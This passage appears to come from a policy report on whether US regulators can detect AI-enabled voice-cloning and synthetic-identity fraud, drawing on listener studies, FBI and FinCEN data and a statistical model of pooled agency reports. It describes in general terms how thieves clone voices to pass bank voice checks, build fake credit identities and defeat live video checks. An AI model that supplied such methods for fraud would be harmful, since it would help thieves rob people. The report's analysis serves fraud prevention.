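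Banks could agree on a measure for impersonation more easily. For every 10,000 calls that passed the telephone identity check, a bank could report how many the customer later denied making. The bank would not need to know whether any voice was synthetic. The figure would still come late, because customers need time to notice that their money has gone, and it would include thefts by relatives. But if the figure doubled in April at banks that had not changed their checks, the financial regulator would have a reason to ask for the recordings while the banks still had them.

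## Voice cloning fraud: one capability seen by many agencies

The March frauds are invented, but thieves have been imitating voices with AI for years, and several US agencies have warned the public about it. Voice cloning is therefore a fairly easy test of whether separate regulators can notice a change in AI, because they already know what to look for. If they still can't tell how common this fraud is, they would probably do worse with something unfamiliar.

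### How a short recording becomes a voice

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a typical cloning tool as having two main parts. An encoder reduces a recording to a set of numbers that capture what is distinctive about the speaker's voice. A decoder then uses those numbers to read out any text in that voice, or to make a recording of someone else sound like it. A fraudster needs a sample of the speaker's voice, perhaps from a video posted online, but the speaker doesn't have to have said the words in the fake.

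A short recording can be enough to clone a voice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, the company made each of the six preset voices it sells from a 15-second recording of an actor. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) notes that ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, has offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

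Automatic voice checks work in a related way. The software reduces the caller's voice and the customer's stored recording to two lists of numbers, a and b, and measures how similar they are. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, used a common measure called cosine similarity to compare eleven speech models:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows that the lists describe. The score is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. If a bank accepts any caller who scores above 0.7, a clone that scores 0.75 gets in, even if the real customer usually scores 0.8. Tang and Groh expect that an ordinary system like this would accept many clones, including some that a person would hear as somebody else.

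### What people can and cannot hear

Tang and Groh played pairs of recordings of 100 public figures to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "same" 69% of the time when both recordings were real and from one person, 59% of the time when the second was a clone of that person's voice, and 26% of the time when the recordings were real but from two different people.

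Clones fooled listeners even more often in the study by Barrington and colleagues, who used ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 ordinary speakers. The typical listener judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners were also better at matching two real recordings of the same person than in Tang and Groh's study, perhaps because each speaker had made all the recordings for one project, whereas Tang and Groh used separate interviews and podcasts.

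Judging whether a voice is real or artificial is a different task. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about clips that were either real or generated by one of 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 study with 13 systems. Fakes made with commercial tools were the hardest to catch, with 61.3% recognised. Players accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7% in the 2021 study.

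These players had chosen to take part, knew that some clips were fake and saw the right answer after each guess. Someone answering the phone has none of those advantages. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real fraud by using the opening lines of bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Its 22 participants were right 37.5% of the time, worse than chance. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample is tiny and the AI voices were generic, not copies of particular people.

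Most experiments on detecting voice clones use strangers' voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones of unfamiliar speakers can sound as real as human voices. People may know a relative's voice well enough to notice small mistakes in a clone. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier studies, five of which found that people were right 60% to 80% of the time. However, in one of the others, listeners recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake in only 37% of cases.

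Software detects fake voices better than people do if it has a recording. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, but only 83.7% on fakes from the type of model that dominates open-source speech tools. The researchers warn that such detectors often fail on unfamiliar systems. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech.

### One call, six partial records

Suppose a thief copies a man's voice from a video on social media and uses it to telephone his grandmother, a retired teacher in Ohio. Posing as her grandson, the thief says he has crashed a car, is in custody and needs $9,000 for bail by noon. She wires the money and discovers the fraud two days later, when she talks to her real grandson.

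The telephone company has a record of the number the call appeared to come from, the time and the length, but no recording. It may also know whether another company vouched for the caller's number, under a system that US networks use against faked caller IDs. Researchers sometimes record illegal calls with a honeypot, a set of telephone numbers used only to receive unsolicited calls. According to *Robocalls* (2026), a team at North Carolina State University recorded 232,723 automated calls this way in 23 months. But honeypots catch callers who dial at random or in bulk, so they are unlikely to record a thief who targets a particular person, as this one did.

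The bank sees a wire that the customer approved and had enough money to cover. In the March case, the customer never made the call that emptied her savings, so the payment was unauthorised. Here the thief persuaded the customer to pay, and *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that US rules protecting people from theft do not require the bank to refund her. The bank may still file a suspicious activity report if it learns about the fraud, but the form has no box for a cloned voice.

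What the federal agencies learn depends on where a victim complains, if she complains at all. She could tell the FCC about the call, which would give it a telephone number and her description of the voice. The FTC would be interested in the impostor and the lost money. The FBI takes complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which asks victims to document the scammer's name, how and when the scammer made contact, how the victim paid, where the money went, and a thorough description, according to the Columbus Banner Press. That list does not include whether the voice seemed artificial.

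A privacy authority would probably not hear about the fraud, because nobody stole the grandson's video and so no organisation has a data breach to report. If the family lived in Britain, he could complain to the Information Commissioner's Office that somebody had misused his voice, but he could not say who. In the United States, his complaint would go back to the FTC.

An official who collected all these records could reconstruct the payment and perhaps trace the call, but couldn't establish that AI had made the voice, because nobody recorded the call. The grandmother is the only witness, and the experiments suggest that she is unreliable.

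### Who noticed and who acted

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | An energy firm loses €220,000 to a caller who imitates a chief executive's voice |
| March 2023 | The FTC warns the public that scammers are cloning relatives' voices for fake emergencies |
| November 2023 | The FCC opens an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls |
| January 2024 | Voters in New Hampshire receive calls in a copy of President Biden's voice |
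| February 2024 | The FCC rules that AI voices count as artificial under robocall law |
| March 2024 | OpenAI previews a voice cloning tool and recommends phasing out voice authentication |
| November 2024 | FinCEN alerts banks to deepfake fraud |
| December 2024 | The FBI warns that criminals are using generative AI for financial fraud |
| April 2025 | Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech on deepfakes and bank security |
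| April 2026 | The FBI publishes its first count of complaints that mention AI |

The sector regulators did fairly well here. The FCC started its inquiry two months before the fake Biden calls (Akin Gump, *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The calls told Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary and reached tens of thousands of people, according to Barrington and colleagues. A political consultant commissioned them, and a magician made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. The FCC issued its ruling on AI-generated robocalls within weeks. It later fined the consultant $6 million and the telephone company that transmitted the calls $1 million.

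The FCC could move quickly because it did not need a new law. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) applied those words to AI. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that this includes calls in which a live person controls the artificial voice. The ruling could therefore apply to the thief who called Ohio, but someone would have to find him and show that the voice was artificial.

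The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) explains that robocalls using AI voices remain legal under restrictions, and that a telemarketer may generally make them with the called person's prior written consent. Some headlines and the FCC's own press release wrongly announced that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. Fraudsters were already breaking the law, so the FCC's ruling helps mostly with enforcement. The FCC (2024) said the ruling gave state attorneys general new tools against voice cloning scams.

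OpenAI's advice was unusual because a developer was publicly telling another industry that one of that industry's defences had become unsafe. The advice supports the argument that developers see a capability early. OpenAI had been selling preset voices made with the same model, Voice Engine, since November 2023, and had shown the cloning feature only to a few trusted partners. But it was not far ahead of criminals. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* reports that Pindrop, a voice security company, found fraudsters already using synthetic voices to get past automated telephone checks. By then ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning to the public for some time.

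Nobody had to follow the advice, and some companies had reasons not to. ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, called the idea of abandoning it "misguided and incorrect" in *Real Human?* (2024). Tang and Groh wrote in November 2026 that voice checks were still widely used to secure financial accounts. Banks may not have ignored the warning, since they can reasonably keep a voice check as part of a larger set of checks. But the continued use of voice checks shows that a developer's warning may change little unless a bank regulator takes it up.

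Agencies warned about voice cloning long before they officially measured its use. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) appeared on 7 April 2026, about seven years after the energy firm lost its money, three years after the FTC's first warning and 27 months after the Biden calls. Voice cloning has no launch date, so none of these intervals is the single correct measure of the delay. The warnings seem to have been prompted more by individual cases, news and public demonstrations than by a rise in complaint figures.

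### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) contains 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million. They make up 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in losses. Voice cloning is only part of this, since the label also covers fake profiles, machine-written messages, videos and much else. The shares differ a good deal by type of crime:

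| Type of crime | Complaints | Share that mention AI | Losses | Share in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.648 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.047 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 0.8% | $798 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier to redirect a company's payments, sometimes with a cloned voice. The grandmother's complaint would fall under confidence fraud, which includes calls from a relative in distress. The FBI puts losses from distress calls in 2025 at just over $5 million. That is less than a thousandth of the losses from investment fraud, which is surprising for a crime that has produced so many warnings. Distress calls may be rare, each one may take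 little money, or the victims may be too embarrassed to complain.

The AI label means only that the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", not that an investigator found any AI. If the grandmother writes only that the caller sounded exactly like her grandson, her complaint contains no such reference, but a complaint about the same fraud would contain one if she added that it must have been AI.

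The difficulty is clearest in investment fraud, where complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.648 billion in losses. The FBI says this gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because the figures would be the same if most of the other $8 billion went to fraudsters who used ordinary scripts, stolen photographs and human labour. The FBI itself describes cryptocurrency scams run from Southeast Asia with the forced labour of trafficked people.

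People can mention AI when the criminal did not use it, so the $893 million isn't a safe minimum either, although some commentators treat it as one, as in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Someone who reports investing in a sham "AI trading robot" has mentioned AI, whether or not the robot existed. People also mistake human voices for artificial ones. Suppose 1,000 people report impersonation calls and 100 of the callers used a clone. If these people judged voices as well as Müller and Choong's players, they would correctly identify 71 of the clones but also suspect 323 of the 900 human callers. Fewer than one in five of the 394 complaints that mentioned AI would involve it.

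Unlike people playing a listening game, many real victims will not think of AI at all, so the true proportions could be very different. The calculation shows only that the label can be wrong in both directions. Correcting for this requires investigating what the criminals actually used in a sample of labelled and unlabelled complaints.

The FBI says that each complaint has one crime type, but its breakdown of AI complaints by crime type adds up to only 13,496 of the 22,364. A smaller proportion is missing in the report as a whole, where the listed crime types cover about 768,000 of the million complaints. The shares in the table could therefore be somewhat too low.

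The figures cannot show a trend yet. The FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024, so the first year-on-year comparison will come with the 2026 figures. Even then, a rise could mean that more criminals used AI, or that more victims had read about it. A yearly total would also hide a change that took five weeks. But the FBI already has the data for weekly checks. It received about 430 complaints a week that mentioned AI, enough for a sudden doubling to stand out.

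The FTC, which counts fraud separately, recorded $7.9 billion in investment scam losses for 2025, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FBI recorded $8.6 billion. Adding the two figures could count some losses twice, because a victim may have complained to both agencies. Finding out how far they overlap would require comparing individual complaints, and the United States has no national strategy on scams that would assign that job to anyone.

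Both agencies also see only a small part of what criminals attempt. Vigna (2026) reports in *However worried you are about AI deepfakes, you're not worried enough* that fraudsters have at least tried to defraud most Americans. A person who hangs up on a cloned voice has usually lost nothing and seldom files a complaint.

### One model or many tools

Real cloned voices can come from many different systems, unlike those in the March example, which all came from one updated model. Müller and Choong tested 138 speech systems, including 65 in the two groups that listeners found hardest to detect. Bhatti and colleagues considered five commercial services before choosing one for their scam scripts. Gohsen and colleagues tried several open-source voice-cloning programs, including F5-TTS, StyleTTS 2 and TorToise. A thief can run such a program on his own computer, where no company logs his requests.

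There is little public evidence on which of these tools fraudsters use. The Biden calls appear to have been made with ElevenLabs, but they are a poor guide to ordinary fraud. Thousands of people received the same political message, which gave investigators many witnesses and an obvious reason to investigate. The grandmother's caller spoke to one person and left no recording. The FBI's figures do not break down complaints by tool, and victims are unlikely to know which one was used.

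A recording might help, because speech systems can leave faint traces in the sound they produce. *STOPA* (2025) is a database of fake speech for developing ways to find these traces, which researchers call source tracing. It covers the difficult case of a recording from a system the investigator has never seen. Investigators are likely to face that case often, since new tools keep appearing. Telephone lines also strip out part of the sound, which would presumably make the traces harder to find.

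Even a perfect trace might identify only one component of the system behind a fraud. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an experimental system that combines a language model with speech synthesis and telephone software to hold scam conversations by itself. In a fraud built like this, one company's general-purpose model might generate the words while another company's product converts them to speech. If these frauds became more successful, an improvement in either product could be the cause.

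Voice cloning also seems to have developed gradually rather than in a jump. People caught nearly the same share of fakes in Müller and Choong's study as in 2021, although the two studies used different systems and the best new ones fool people more often than the average suggests. The ease of cloning seems to have changed more. In 2026 a fraudster can choose among dozens of tools, some of them free. This kind of change builds up over years as products get cheaper, so the agencies' figures may never all rise in the same month.

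If fraudsters do use many cheap tools, model-level oversight would be weakened most. An inspector at ElevenLabs could learn a lot about the company's customers, but the fraudsters among them could switch to another service or download a program. Oversight would still be worth having if two or three companies supplied the tools for most of the fraud, and nobody has shown that they don't. A regulator could also test each new release of a commercial voice tool, as it could with open-weight models, since anyone can buy these tools.

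Sector regulators lose less, because their best responses do not depend on the tool. The FCC's ruling covers any artificial voice, and a bank regulator that told banks to stop relying on voice checks would protect customers from all 138 systems. Many tools would, however, remove the sudden rise in fraud that might alert a regulator. If impersonation fraud grows by 3% a month as tools improve one by one, no monthly report will look alarming, but fraud will be 43% higher after a year.

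A joint reporting body would do better to group fraud cases by method than by AI model. An analyst who looked for a shared model behind a thousand frauds might find twenty different ones and wrongly conclude that the cases had nothing in common. Victims can't say which program made a voice, and often can't tell whether a program made it at all, but nearly all of them could say whether the caller sounded like somebody they knew. If the FBI, the FTC and the FCC all asked that question on their complaint forms, the analyst could count the answers together.

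## Synthetic identities: a fraud that often has no complaining victim

The grandmother in Ohio knew within two days that somebody had robbed her. Victims of ordinary identity theft also find out eventually, when they get a bill they don't recognize. But if a thief borrows money in the name of a person who doesn't exist, the bills don't reach a real person, and there may be nobody to discover the fraud. The Federal Reserve's *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021) describes this crime as combining pieces of personal information to fabricate a person or entity, and using the result dishonestly for gain.

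### How a thief builds a person

Suppose a thief buys a seven-year-old girl's Social Security number, which someone else stole from a clinic. He combines it with an invented name, Paul Renner, a 1991 birth date, a rented mailbox and a prepaid phone, then applies for a credit card. The lender requests Renner's file from a credit bureau, a company that records people's borrowing. The bureau has no file on him, so the lender rejects the application. But applying for credit can itself create a file, as the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed White Paper Examines Synthetic ID Fraud* (2019) explains, so the next lender that checks may find one for Renner.

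The thief then builds a credit history for the identity. He gets a card with a $300 limit, buys petrol with it and pays every bill on time. He may also persuade someone with a good credit record to add Renner to an existing card, so that some of that record appears in Renner's file. After a year or two, several lenders will lend Renner larger sums. The thief borrows as much as he can from all of them at once and disappears, which the industry calls a bust-out. Other people invent an identity only to escape a bad credit record or get a job. They keep paying their bills, so their lenders lose nothing and have no reason to investigate.

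Synthetic identity fraud doesn't require AI. In a 2019 white paper, the Federal Reserve traced the fraud to gaps in the credit process, according to Biometric Update's *Federal Reserve warns U.S. payments ecosystem of synthetic identity fraud risk*. During the pandemic, invented borrowers also got money from the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's emergency loans to small businesses.

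### What generative AI adds

Criminals use generative AI to make synthetic identities quickly and to make them seem more like real people, according to the Boston Fed's *Synthetic identity fraud*. Most obviously, they use it to forge documents. According to a FinCEN (2024) alert on deepfakes, banks have told the Treasury that criminals use AI to alter or generate the pictures on driving licences and passports. The criminals combine these pictures with stolen or invented personal details.

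A generated face gives a fraudster an advantage over a stolen photograph because no real person can recognise it as their own. A bank might still find the face by searching online if the fraudster took it from a public gallery of AI-made faces.

AI can also supply a consistent history. The Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) describes fraudsters using AI to make fake websites and social media profiles as well as identity documents. Many of the warning signs FinCEN gives banks are inconsistencies, such as conflicting documents or a face that looks too old for the birth date. A thief who generates all of these materials together can make the details match. PYMNTS's *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (2026) describes machine-generated applicants designed to look ideal to automated lending systems.

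Some banks ask new customers to appear live on camera. A thief can use webcam software to show a prepared video, or tools that generate answers to the bank's prompts. He may also complain of repeated technical trouble and ask to switch to another way of communicating. FinCEN still recommended live checks in 2024, because a deepfake's responses may be inconsistent. Video generation has improved since then, so the advice may now be too optimistic.

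There is good evidence that forged identities get past banks' checks. FinCEN found that criminals had opened accounts with identities they were suspected of making with AI, and had used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often detected the forgeries only when they reviewed the account-opening documents again, or when something else about the account looked wrong. Nobody knows how many forged documents pass the first check and are never reviewed again.

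Sending forgeries through the checks would give a better measure. The Department of Homeland Security has a programme that tests whether commercial products can detect fake documents, match a selfie to an identity photo and tell a live person from a recording. If the department ran the same test every month with forgeries from the newest tools, it could see a jump in the tools' capabilities before any bank lost money.

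### One invented person and four regulators

In this version of the March example, the thief uses the updated model to forge Renner's driving licence.

| When | What happens | What the organisation records | What its regulator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Thieves copy the files of a children's clinic | A breach affecting 6,000 patients | A breach notice |
| March 2026 | Renner opens a bank account with the forged licence | A new customer | Nothing |
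| May 2026 | He takes out a telephone contract with an expensive handset, and later stops paying | An unpaid bill | Nothing |
| September 2026 | A sham clinic bills his health insurer for treatment | A paid claim | Ordinary claims data, unless an auditor picks the clinic |
| April 2027 | He borrows $18,000 from the bank and disappears | A bad debt, by the autumn | A slightly higher total for bad debts |

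Only the children's clinic reported anything unusual at the time, almost two years before Renner opened his account. Its notice to the health department described the breach but did not list the 6,000 Social Security numbers, so an official could not use it to find Renner. The girl's parents have no reason to look for a credit file in her name. She turns 18 in 2037 and may then discover that a lender links her number to an old debt.

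The best evidence against Renner is that his number belongs to a child, while his licence gives his year of birth as 1991. The bank has the number and the licence, and the clinic knows the girl's age, but neither has a reason to call the other. A joint reporting body would not necessarily find the contradiction either, because it would receive the breach notice and perhaps nothing about Renner. Someone would have to match the underlying records, which is more work than pooling reports and intrudes more on people's privacy.

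### When the lender books the loss as a bad debt

After Renner disappears, the bank writes to his mailbox, calls his prepaid number and gets no reply. Many real borrowers in financial trouble also stop answering. US banks generally write off unpaid card debt after 180 days. Unless somebody asks whether Renner ever existed, the bank will record his debt as an ordinary credit loss.

That can hide a large change. Suppose a bank writes off 2,000 card debts a month, of which 100 belong to invented people. If a better forgery tool doubles that number to 200, the total rises by 5% to 2,100, which a supervisor might attribute to unemployment or higher interest rates. The figure would also arrive late, because the bank would write off Renner's debt more than a year and a half after the update that helped him open the account.

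The bank could pick 200 written-off debts at random and check whether each borrower was real. But this takes staff time and is unlikely to recover much money, since an invented borrower can't be sued. A bank that can absorb the losses may reasonably decide not to check, even though its regulator would learn a lot from the results.

Banks also lacked a shared definition of synthetic identity fraud. When the Federal Reserve announced its own in April 2021, it said that differing definitions had made the fraud difficult to identify and address. Twelve industry experts had worked on the wording since the previous September, according to National Mortgage News' *How Fed aims to help lenders spot synthetic identity fraud*. Mike Timoney, who works on payment security at the Boston Fed, expected the definition to prevent "mis-categorization of losses", as quoted by FiVerity, an anti-fraud company.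 But the definition is only a recommendation, so a bank can still classify Renner as a customer who didn't pay.

The published estimates of losses reflect this confusion:

- National Mortgage News gave an estimate of $6 billion soon after the definition came out;
- in February 2022 the Federal Reserve cited an estimate of $20 billion for US financial institutions in 2020 alone;
- the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) cites FiVerity's figure of more than $35 billion for 2023.

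These figures come from different estimates, so they don't form a series. The first two differ by $14 billion although they appeared within about a year of each other. Losses may have risen sharply between 2020 and 2023, but chatbots and image generators only became popular towards the end of that period, and the figures don't measure how much of any rise came from AI.

### What came of the Treasury's search term

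FinCEN's alert of 13 November 2024 was the main official attempt in the United States to attribute such frauds to AI. FinCEN asked banks to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in the note field and the narrative of any suspicious activity report connected with the alert. It also listed nine warning signs, including a webcam plugin during a live check and a customer who refuses to verify their identity by a second method. It cautioned that no single sign is proof.

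The alert is some of the best evidence that existing regulators can notice risks from general-purpose AI. FinCEN said it had seen an increase, starting in 2023, in reports that described suspected deepfakes. Banks had therefore been mentioning AI in their narratives before anyone gave them a term for it, and officials had noticed. But FinCEN gave no figures, and it also drew on public sources and information from law enforcement, so it is hard to say how much the banks' reports contributed. The increase had been going on for at least ten months when FinCEN issued the alert.

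Firms file about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year. Two years after the alert, FinCEN does not appear to have published a count of the reports that use the term. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the alert without a count, but says that more than 65,480 reports mentioned a programme under which banks share information with each other. The Treasury's 2026 risk assessment also repeats the alert's findings about deepfake identities without a count, but the same chapter says that firms filed over 155,000 reports about the financial exploitation of older people in the year after a 2022 advisory on that subject.

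FinCEN's *Financial Trend Analyses*, its list of published studies of bank reports, also had no study of deepfakes in mid-2026. Its study of identity-related activity was published in January 2024 and covers 2021, before the increase began.

FinCEN may know more than it has published. In fiscal 2025 it gave about 540 analytical reports to law enforcement and other customers, and some could have been about deepfakes. Officials at 464 agencies can also search the bank reports directly. But a telephone company or a clinic can't prepare for a trend that appears only in a confidential report, and outsiders can't check whether the search term worked.

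A search term can lead to a useful study. In September 2023 FinCEN gave banks a search term for cryptocurrency investment scams, in which criminals befriend people online and persuade them to put money into fake investments. Three years later FinCEN published an analysis of more than 33,000 reports and $12.7 billion in losses, according to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*. Each financial institution had typically seen only one phase of a scam, so the analysis needed reports from many institutions.

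The study of elder exploitation took 22 months from advisory to publication. At that pace, a study of deepfakes would have appeared in September 2026, and at the pace of the cryptocurrency study, it would appear in November 2027. Either would be too late to warn anyone about a change that took five weeks. FinCEN can work faster. It published its study of 2024 fentanyl reports in April 2025, but even a three-month delay would be long for this purpose.

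Any count could also rise without an increase in fraud if banks looked harder, as could the number of reports that Israel's authority collects. The term covers cloned voices and fake videos of executives as well as false identities, so the total would not measure synthetic identities alone.

Another kind of delay arose in November 2026, when FinCEN took some systems offline after an intruder got into part of its network. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that the filing website stayed open but FinCEN extended deadlines for affected firms. Some reports about that autumn's frauds will therefore arrive late.

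### Students and employees who are somebody else

In student aid fraud, an agency did connect the signs that different institutions had seen separately. A criminal uses an invented or borrowed identity to enrol a student at a college. The government pays the student's aid, and the college deducts its fees and refunds the rest to a bank account. The college may see a student who never does any work, while the bank sees a new customer receiving money from a respectable source.

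On 24 July 2026 FinCEN published an alert that linked the two. The law firm Orrick (2026) lists some of the warning signs, including:

- a refund that belongs to one person but goes into an unrelated person's account;
- a new account whose only income is student aid refunds;
- several accounts opened online within a short time, each of which receives one refund.

The last sign is particularly useful because it doesn't depend on spotting a forgery. Twenty accounts opened with perfectly forged driving licences would still share an odd pattern. FinCEN could describe that pattern to every bank at once, whereas a single college or bank might have seen only one refund.

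The alert does more to connect the events than to show that AI was involved. FinCEN asked banks to include a new term, "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD", in their reports, tick the box for other types of fraud, and write "Federal Student Aid Fraud" beside it. These labels identify the programme that lost the money, not the tool the criminal used. FinCEN introduced a separate term for healthcare fraud in March, so a bank might report one set of AI-made identities under two terms, depending on where the money came from. The bank could also add the deepfake term, but only if somebody suspected a deepfake. An official looking for a jump in forgery would need to search across all these labels.

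Criminals also use stolen identities, deepfakes and AI-made credentials to get hired, and then enter the employer's systems through a genuine staff account, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Employees Are Banks' Newest Insider Threat* (2026). An employer may pay such a worker for months without suspecting anything, particularly if the work is good. But the real person whose identity was stolen might eventually complain, for example when the tax authority asks about wages they never earned.

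### Easier to trace than a voice, if anybody looks

Synthetic identities compare worst with voice cloning in how often the fraud gets recorded. Most victims of a cloned voice find out that their money is gone, and some tell the FBI. Renner's bank, by contrast, has to work out that there was a crime before anyone can report it. A failed attempt is even harder to notice, because a bank that rejects Renner's application may think it has declined another customer with a thin credit history.

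Attribution may be easier here than in telephone fraud. Hardly anyone records a fraudulent call, but a bank that opens accounts online may keep the picture of the licence and the video from the identity check. An investigator can examine those files months later with better software than the bank had at the time. FinCEN found that banks often caught forgeries on a second review, which suggests that this works in practice. A later examination can't show which model made the picture, but it could show that forgeries of a certain quality had become common.

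Frauds that use synthetic identities can also be linked to each other in more ways than frauds that use cloned voices. Each invented person needs a Social Security number, an address and a telephone, and a thief with fifty invented people may reuse some of these details. AI makes it easy to give each one a different face and history, which removes some of these links, but it doesn't provide a new Social Security number that belongs to an adult of the right age.

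Regulators have been slower to act, perhaps because they have had no equivalent of the fake Biden calls. The Federal Reserve has offered a definition of synthetic identity fraud and educational materials, and it later added guidance on generative AI to those materials. Banks bear the losses, so they have an incentive to act without being told, but they can also treat those losses as a cost of lending.

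Synthetic identity fraud is a stronger argument for joining information across sectors than voice cloning is. EPCOR's *Key Takeaways Fighting Synthetic ID Fraud* says it is difficult for an organisation to fight this fraud alone, and the student aid alert shows what an agency with reports from many banks can add. But an office that pooled only incident reports would miss Renner, because nobody filed one about him. It would need the power to compare identity records, or at least to ask whether the same number had appeared with two different birth dates. The independent information exchange proposed in the Federal Reserve's *Surviving a Scam* is for scams and would draw on existing sources, so it might not cover a borrower whom no bank had recognised as false.

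Synthetic identity fraud gives less support to the view that existing regulators can notice risks from general-purpose AI. FinCEN saw a rise in suspected deepfakes in banks' reports, but those reports omit invented customers whom no bank suspects. The bad debts these customers leave are too mixed up with ordinary ones to help regulators notice the fraud.

Supporters of model-level oversight have a better argument about early warning here than with voice cloning. If losses take more than a year to appear and no victim complains, testing a new model's ability to forge a licence may be the only way to notice a jump in that ability as it happens. Anthropic's discovery of a service that made synthetic identities shows that a developer can also catch some of the people involved. But open-source tools are as big a gap here as they are for voices, and FinCEN warned in 2024 that users might remove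 their safeguards. A financial regulator could also run its own test by making 100 false licences with the thieves' tools and counting how many of its banks would accept them to open an account.

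## When pooled reports reveal what no single agency can see

A joint reporting body is more likely to notice frauds that people report than to notice an invented borrower like Paul Renner. The following example uses made-up figures to illustrate how much pooling helps. It assumes monthly counts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which is a good approximation for counts in the hundreds and a rough one for counts of about ten.

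### Four agencies and one jump

Suppose the financial, medical and communications regulators and the data protection authority each receive an average of 400 reports of impersonation a month. If the reports arrive independently, each agency's monthly count has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20, the square root of 400. Each agency raises an alarm at 460 reports, three standard deviations above its average. An agency would exceed that threshold by chance alone about once in 740 months.

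In March the updated model adds 30 reports at each agency. For the agencies separately:

- the jump is 30 / 20 = 1.5 standard deviations;
- an agency now expects 430 reports, so chance has to supply another 30 before the alarm goes off, which has a probability of about 7%;
- the probability that all four miss the jump is 0.933⁴ = 0.76, so the chance of at least one alarm is about 24%.

If a joint body adds the four counts together:

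- the average is 4 × 400 = 1,600;
- the standard deviation is √(4 × 20²) = 40;
- the jump is 120 / 40 = 3 standard deviations;
- the alarm line is 1,720, which is also the count the body now expects, so the chance of an alarm is 50%.

The jump is four times as large in the pooled reports, but the chance variation is only twice as large, because a month with few reports at one agency partly offsets a month with many at another.

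Even the 24% overstates how well the separate alarms work, because four agencies have four chances of a false alarm. To keep false alarms as rare as they are with pooled reports, each agency would have to set its threshold at 3.4 standard deviations. The chance that at least one of them noticed the jump would then be 11%.

An agency that can't pool its reports can wait instead. If the jump lasts, the financial regulator will have 120 extra reports on a base of 1,600 after four months, the same as the pool had after one. Pooling therefore provides that evidence three months sooner, which matters a good deal for a capability that reaches every bank within five weeks.

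### Where the pool loses its advantage

The four agencies' counts may not vary independently. If a television programme about fraud prompts people to complain to all of them, the counts will rise together. Suppose the correlation between any two agencies is 0.3, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always rise and fall together. The variance of the pooled count, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then 4 × 400 + 12 × 0.3 × 400 = 3,040. The standard deviation is about 55, so the jump is only 2.2 standard deviations.

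If the joint body raises its alarm line to account for correlation between the agencies' reports, it has about a 21% chance of noticing the risk. That is no better than the chance that at least one of the four agencies notices it alone, although pooling still produces fewer false alarms. If the body wrongly assumes the reports are independent and leaves the line at 1,720, it will get a false alarm about every five and a half years instead of every 62.

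Pooling can also hide a concentrated harm. If all 120 extra reports are about banks, the financial regulator sees a jump of six standard deviations and is almost certain to raise an alarm. The pooled total still rises by three, so an office that looks only at the total has a 50% chance of missing a harm that is obvious to the financial regulator.

Statisticians have studied this choice for networks of sensors. According to *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024), adding the evidence from all the sensors works best when a change affects many of them, and watching the single most extreme reading works best when it affects few. "Few" here means roughly well below the square root of the total, or well below ten sensors out of 100. A joint body would not know in advance which kind of change to expect.

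One compromise, described in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012), assumes that some fraction of the data streams has changed and combines the evidence from each stream accordingly, without needing to know which ones changed. Another method adds up only the readings that pass a local threshold. In tests, it did about as well as a plain sum when many streams had changed, and better when few had. With this second method, a regulator would have to send figures to the joint body only in unusual months.

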